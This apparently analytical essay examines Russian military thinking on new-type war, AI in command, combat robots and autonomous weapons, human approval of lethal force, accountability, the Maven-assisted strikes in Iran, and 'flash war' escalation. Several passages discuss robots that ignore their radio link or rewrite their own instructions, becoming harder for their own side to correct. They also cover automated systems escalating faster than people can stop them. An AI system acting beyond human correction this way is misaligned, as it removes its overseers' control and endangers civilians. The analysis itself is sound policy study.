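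Russia's best-known helicopter assault of the war took place on its first day, in February 2022, at Hostomel airfield near Kyiv. Ukrainian forces shot down several helicopters, and the troops who landed had to fight without the reinforcements they expected. Drones have since added to the danger. In December 2024, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that a missile from a naval drone had shot down a Russian Mi-8 transport helicopter over the Black Sea. Neither case involved the machine that Popov and Khamzatov had in mind, and an irregular enemy without good air defence would be less dangerous, though irregular fighters can also afford small attack drones.

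Pukhov and Baluyevsky want to keep the infantry fighting vehicle and make it the basis of the army's armoured forces. They favour vehicles of 30–40 tonnes with active defences against drones, and call the American Bradley ideal for this war. Troops would also advance on foot, on motorcycles and in light vehicles. Helicopters are not on their list. Pukhov and Baluyevsky are otherwise keen to abandon old equipment, and think the tank has lost its role as the main means of breaking through.

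### Winning without weapons

Popov and Khamzatov thought better weapons and faster command would not be enough. They held that "contemporary social technologies" could neutralise even the most sophisticated physical weapons, because a state can collapse while its army is still intact. They believed the main aim of future war would be to control or paralyse the opponent, and that seizing ground would matter less. They expected informational, cyber and even psychopharmaceutical weapons to develop alongside conventional ones.

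Popov and Khamzatov therefore distinguish the immediate enemy in a new-type war from that enemy's sponsor. If a foreign power is paying and supplying the rebels, they think it is better to strike that power first, by financial, economic, cyber or informational means, before using physical force.

Popov's 2014 chapter describes the problem this is meant to solve, a "cloud adversary" whose fighters come from many countries and whose money, training camps and supplies are abroad, in states not formally at war. The government under attack has no obvious target to bomb, and nuclear weapons become a meaningless "toy". Popov writes that the Syrian army appeared to outnumber the rebels ten to one, but that the real balance was fifty to one or more in the rebels' favour once their foreign resources were counted. He gives no calculation for the second figure. He also accepts the Russian government's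 claim that the rebels carried out the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus; the United States and ten other governments blamed the Syrian government.

The advice to strike the sponsor first is risky because it works only if a government has identified the sponsor correctly. Russian officials have often seen Western involvement in protests that had plenty of local causes. A government that tried to prevent a war by attacking the wrong country's banks or power grid could start one instead.

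Popov and Khamzatov's historical examples are mixed as well. They cite Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011 and Ukraine in 2014 as states whose armed forces could not save them, and add that nuclear weapons did not save the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union is a good example, and Ukraine is a fair one if they mean the fall of the government, but Iraq is a poor one. Popov's own chapter reproduces figures from the American analyst Anthony Cordesman, who counted 41,404 sorties, 955 cruise missiles and nearly 20,000 precision munitions in that campaign. Many Iraqi soldiers may have lost the will to fight, but the bombing was a major reason.

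Some Russian authors disagreed with them at the time. Zimonin and the weapons specialists V.V. Selivanov and D. Ilyin expected physical force to remain central. Since 2022 the evidence has favoured the sceptics, because the Ukrainian state did not collapse under Russian pressure and the fighting has gone on for years. According to Russian statistics from early 2025, cited by Pukhov and Baluyevsky, drones cause more than 70% of military casualties.

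Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, found that the invasion had turned Russian attention back to winning large conventional wars, at least for the moment. But some scholars have concluded from the same war that large-scale force is futile, and so have become more interested in indirect methods. Their conclusions could support Popov and Khamzatov's argument.

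### AI in Russian command

Russia has been trying to build its own version of network-centric warfare since 2008, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Tracing Russia’s Path to Network-Centric Military Capability*. By 2021 the effort seemed to be going well. McDermott (2021), in *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, wrote that Moscow had created an integrated reconnaissance-fire system to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, and had tested it in exercises and in operations in Ukraine and Syria. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, had said in 2018 that tank and motorised rifle units would get automated command systems.

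Pukhov and Baluyevsky say that a shortage of communications technology forced Russia to improvise in the full-scale war, and the network they praise most is American. Their account deserves more weight than the earlier optimism, because exercises and the war in Syria strained Russian communications much less.

Cheap drones have still made at least some strikes faster. They combine reconnaissance with attack, so the crew that finds a gun can often hit it without reporting to anyone. This shortens the command cycle by removing people from it, and needs little AI. Pukhov and Baluyevsky give no strike times, so the size of the gain is unclear. In January 2026 they predicted that AI would remain secondary "for a long time", which could easily prove too cautious.

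Puranen and Kukkola, of the Finnish National Defence University, studied what Russian military authors wrote about AI between January 2014 and October 2024 and found seven common assumptions. The first is that AI will improve command. Older Russian command systems follow rules that programmers fixed in advance, but Russian theorists expect AI to learn, adapt and help commanders decide with incomplete information. The second is that robots will spread across the battlefield. Autonomous combat robots may be 10 to 15 years away, however, and most authors reject "terminator" androids.

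The other five concern power more broadly. Russian authors see AI as a relatively cheap way to counter stronger opponents and a source of information superiority. They think it could transform military power, and some estimate that it would make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. They also believe it could upset nuclear deterrence, and that a great power needs its own AI to remain sovereign.

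Most of this would have fitted into the 2016 book. Russian authors generally give AI a supporting role in command and do not usually endorse merging human and machine decision-making, while Chinese authors look forward to a "hybrid intelligence" of the two. Puranen and Kukkola also found that Russians, unlike the Chinese, hardly discuss how AI will change military organisation. Whatever the faults of their proposed army, Popov and Khamzatov were unusual in asking what new technology would mean for its structure.

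Actual use is harder to establish. Many Russian authors consider Ukraine a showcase for AI, but Puranen and Kukkola call AI "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in the war. They finished their article in October 2025, and the field changes quickly, so their assessment may be out of date. But in October 2026 the roboticist Vyacheslav Pshikhopov, speaking to the Russian television channel Zvezda, described AI management of the battlefield, meaning the coordination of drones, crewed vehicles and soldiers, as something to strive for. He expected fundamentally new swarm technology within three years.

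Pshikhopov also thinks such systems will cancel out the human qualities that win battles. This is nearly the reverse of knowledge-centric war, in which individual soldiers understand more and so have more to decide.

Either version would need a lot of computing power. Pukhov and Baluyevsky think computing power will soon matter more than territory or resources. They expect Russia to fall behind the leading countries because it lacks the skills, the factories and a large enough market.

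## Human control and the risks of machine decisions

Popov and Khamzatov doubted combat robots because the machines were not good enough. At the February 2016 round table, neither man set a moral limit on what a machine may decide or called for a "human in the loop", an arrangement in which a person must approve a machine's action, above all the use of lethal force. Their two short speeches are weak evidence of what they believed, and they may have taken human approval for granted, since nearly all ground robots were remotely controlled. But other speakers did ask what would happen when a robot killed the wrong people.

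### An objection that can expire

Popov's worry that loose terms would give officials false expectations applies in battle as well as in procurement. An official who thinks a remotely controlled vehicle can fight alone will plan operations it cannot carry out. The opposite mistake, believing that a machine is waiting for approval when it is not, may be worse.

Khamzatov said, in Military Review's translation, that artificial intelligence lacked information about its surroundings and the enemy's countermeasures. He also wanted theorists to describe combined-arms combat, in which infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft fight together, well enough for programmers to turn the description into algorithms. A robot programmed only for its own task might drive into its own side's artillery fire. Khamzatov warned that even specialists often could not distinguish essentials from special cases, because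 they had no clear idea of what future war would be like. Programmers would therefore have trouble getting a reliable description from them.

These are sensible engineering points, but Khamzatov made them because he wanted robots to carry out their tasks autonomously. His objection weakens as the machines improve, and machine vision has improved greatly since 2016. Nothing in his speech suggests that he would object to a perfect robot on the grounds that only a person may decide to kill.

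Thomas cites two Russian specialists who wrote in 2019 that only a human operator, working by remote control, could decide to open fire. This may have reflected the limits of the technology more than a principle, since they discussed the timing of fire as an unsolved problem in designing armed robots.

### Who answers for the robot

General Postnikov asked the round table who would be responsible if a robot killed civilians, or if a faulty program made it kill its own side's soldiers. He suggested the manufacturer, the programmer, the commander "or someone else", and left the question open.

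It is hard to decide who is responsible when a robot attacks civilians by mistake. Suppose a company tests a robot in open country and a commander sends it into a town, where it mistakes a family car for a military vehicle. The company can say that nobody should have used the robot there, and the commander can say that the manual gave no warning. The programmer may have written one small part of the code years before. War crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness, so all three could have been careless without committing one. Russian lawyers are still debating the matter. Evseev (2025), in *«Прекрасное далеко»? Искусственный интеллект и международные преступления* ("'The beautiful far-away'? Artificial intelligence and international crimes"), examines the most common approaches to assigning responsibility for the unlawful use of autonomous weapons.

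Boris Putilin, a historian and veteran of Russian military intelligence, made a similar point by comparing robots with remotely controlled drones. He complained that armies write off drone pilots' mistakes as accidental losses, but said that at least a person can be held to account for a war crime. He asked what people would do once drones decided for themselves whom to strike.

Putilin also thought an armed robot was dangerous even with an operator in charge, because nobody could guarantee that the enemy would not take over its controls, that its artificial "brains" would not malfunction, or that a virus would not infect them. He worried about terrorists acquiring such machines too. Requiring a human to approve the robot's actions does not protect against hijacking, because the enemy may then be the one giving approval.

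Later Russian specialists took this danger seriously. Thomas describes a 2020 article that warns of malicious software planted before a robot is used, computer viruses, and false commands such as an order to self-destruct. Its remedy is onboard artificial intelligence that detects the problem and responds. The difficulty is that a robot able to ignore its radio link is harder to jam or hijack, but also harder for its own side to correct.

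Putilin believed that nobody could stop progress in robotics, but he wanted international control of work on artificial intelligence and combat robots. Yevgeny Demidyuk, chief designer at a Russian engineering company, also complained that governments were paying too little attention to controlling military robots. He pointed out that a combat robot breaks the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human. An unattributed passage in the transcript calls for national and international law to limit artificial intelligence, so that machines cannot rebel and destroy humanity. There is no good reason to credit this passage to Popov or Khamzatov.

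### Burenok's warning

Vasily Burenok, a major general in the reserve, gave a fuller account of the limits of machines in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's main journal, in April 2021. He was then president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and had previously headed a Defence Ministry institute that studies which weapons to develop and buy. Fink (2021) reviewed the article for the NATO Defense College in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*.

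Like Popov, he was irritated by loose language, and he complained that it had become fashionable to call any system with a few simple algorithms AI. In his view, a computer has AI if it can make decisions in changing situations, with incomplete information of different kinds, much as a person does. It must also be able to learn, and even to reprogram itself for situations its designers did not foresee.

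Burenok thought a weapon was easier to automate than the command of troops because its task is much narrower. Situations in war do not repeat, so it is practically impossible to write an algorithm for every case. Automation could therefore only prepare information for a commander, who would make the decision. This is a better argument for human judgement than the price of an android, and it applies to headquarters as well as infantry.

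Some of Burenok's views on AI have dated. He saw no sense in building an AI system to do a wide range of tasks, as a person does, but companies have since built general-purpose language models that do this. He also listed conversation in ordinary language among five unsolved problems. Current models converse easily, but Burenok was thinking partly of informal orders given when lives are at risk, and a frightened officer on a bad radio link is harder to understand than an office user.

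Burenok ended by warning that designers who let "even the most perfect system" plan its own actions and change its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path", whose consequences nobody fully understands. But he had defined AI partly by its ability to reprogram itself, so the systems he warned against are very close to the ones he wanted Russia to develop. His 2025 article still recommends more military robots.

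Burenok went further than Popov and Khamzatov did at the round table, because he thought a highly capable machine could also be dangerous. But he warned about machines that rewrite their own instructions, which is different from requiring a person to approve each killing. A simple mine, for example, kills without anyone's approval but doesn't rewrite its instructions, so the warning would not cover it.

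### Less time to think

Popov and Khamzatov expected soldiers to remain superior to robots, but they also wanted a shorter command cycle. These positions are in tension because people need time to use their judgement.

Suppose a command cycle takes thirty minutes, including four for an officer to decide whether to fire. If a better network cuts the other twenty-six minutes to one, the officer's decision takes up four of the remaining five minutes. Any further large reduction has to come from the officer's thinking time, and an army whose enemy completes the cycle in three minutes will be under heavy pressure to cut it.

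Decentralised command, which Popov and Khamzatov favoured for other reasons, can give people more time to assess each target. An officer who receives forty possible targets an hour has ninety seconds for each, but if the network divides them among ten sergeants, each target can have fifteen minutes. However, if a gun will move in five minutes, the sergeant must still decide within that time. The sergeants may also know less than headquarters about nearby civilians, and some of them will be under fire.

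The queue can form again if one person supervises many machines. Thomas describes Unikum, a Russian control system that can manage ten robots at once, assigning their roles, sending them to good positions and searching for targets. The operator remains responsible for attacking the targets they find. If several robots find targets at the same moment, the operator must either make some of them wait or approve attacks without checking them properly, which keeps a human in the loop but adds little control.

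Commanders could instead make more of the decisions beforehand, for example by letting a machine fire only at aircraft, only inside a certain area and only for the next hour. This is reasonable for air defence over an empty sea. It is riskier in a town because, as Burenok argued, the actual situation may differ from the one the commander imagined.

AI can also give people more time. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, found Russian arguments that AI would reduce soldiers' mental burden and help to correct their mistakes. If a program sorts a hundred reports in a second, an officer with four minutes to decide could spend them all on the report that matters. Popov and Khamzatov's confidence in the soldier needs qualifying, because human judgement is worse after two nights without sleep. But commanders decide whether the officer keeps those minutes,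 and they may prefer to fire sooner.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026. According to Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Palantir's AI-based Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

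A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. People may have had longer to consider each one, because many officers can work at once and they may have studied some of the targets long before. Ten officers sharing the work evenly around the clock would have had a little over 14 minutes per target. Still, an army working at this rate would need to carry out so many checks that it would be tempted to shorten them.

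The cause of the strike on the school remains in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

These explanations could all be true, but each would call for a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer using the same record could have approved the strike in good faith, and extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to get newer intelligence. This is close to Khamzatov's complaint that machines lack information about their surroundings, except that here the people would have lacked it too. If somebody gave a warning and others ignored it, the organisation failed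 to use the human judgement it had. If officers trusted the software too readily, they needed training and a real opportunity to say no.

None of the explanations requires a robot that chose its own target. Maven helps people find and select targets. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose AI model Maven reportedly used at the time, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, the model had played in the Minab strike. Requiring a person to approve lethal force would probably have changed little, since a person presumably did approve the strike. A useful rule would also have to specify what the person must check.

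### Wars too fast to stop

The danger is greater when both armies make decisions quickly. On 5 December 2026, RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* ("The Economist warns of the risk of wars that people will not have time to stop") summarised the magazine's concern that a clash between two armies that use AI could escalate out of control, because robotic military systems may make decisions faster than people can assess the consequences. Independent Australia's *AI warfare accelerating beyond human control* gives a similar warning.

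Suppose two armies have systems that automatically return fire, and a fault makes one of them detect an attack that never happened. If each reply takes ten seconds and an officer needs five minutes to discover the mistake, the two sides will have fired thirty times before he does. By then the attacks are real, and the original error may no longer matter to either government. Most fighting would be slower than this because missiles take time to fly and guns run out of ammunition, but cyberattacks have fewer such limits.

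Some writers call this a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because of automated trading. No authority can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt all trading.

A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 shows why slow human judgement can be valuable. An early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with only five and correctly reported a false alarm. Postnikov had named missile-warning systems among the older military technology that people might now call robotic. Petrov had minutes to doubt the warning, and a system designed to respond in seconds would have removed that opportunity.

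Haste can also be dangerous without computers. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, begins a presentation on the threats from military AI with a table of technologies and the strategies they encouraged. The first entry links railways, the telegraph, conscription and mobilisation plans to Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1905, which relied on a quick, crushing victory. In July 1914, governments feared they would lose if they mobilised later than their enemies, so diplomats had very little time. AI could create the same fear and leave governments only minutes to act.

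Popov and Khamzatov treated a faster command cycle as an advantage. But speed can help an army in a battle and still leave it worse off if both governments lose the chance to stop the fighting.

### Russia at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), the talks began with three informal meetings of experts, whose mandate did not specify what they should produce. A formal group of government experts followed. The members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule.

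Russia has long been sceptical of such rules. At a separate round table on combat robots, published in 2016, Andrei Grebenshchikov gave the Foreign Ministry's view that existing humanitarian law, if states strictly observe it, already limits how they may develop and use these weapons. PIR Center (2022) reports that he cited the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The opposing argument there was that some autonomous weapons could cause such vast and lasting destruction that using them would breach the rule on proportionality.

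Russia continued this resistance in December 2024, when it voted against further UN consultations on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly approved them by 166 votes to 3, with only Belarus and North Korea also voting against. Putilin's 2016 call for international control therefore differed from the policy his government has followed.

The reasons for the resistance are fairly obvious. Nadibaidze lists Russia's long borders, shrinking pool of recruits and smaller defence budget than those of its main rivals, which make unmanned weapons attractive. A government that also sees combat robots as a source of prestige and exports will not be eager to restrict them. Nadibaidze quotes Kozyulin's remark in 2017 that they had become a symbol of the revival of Russia's armed forces and "a promising export product".

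Grebenshchikov was right that the existing law applies to robots. An army that sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market cannot excuse itself by saying a machine chose the victims. But Protocol I requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to check that a target is military, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. An officer with thirty minutes can ask for a second drone flight over a building, but two minutes is probably too short for that. Faster weapons could therefore weaken the law's protection of civilians without any change to its text.
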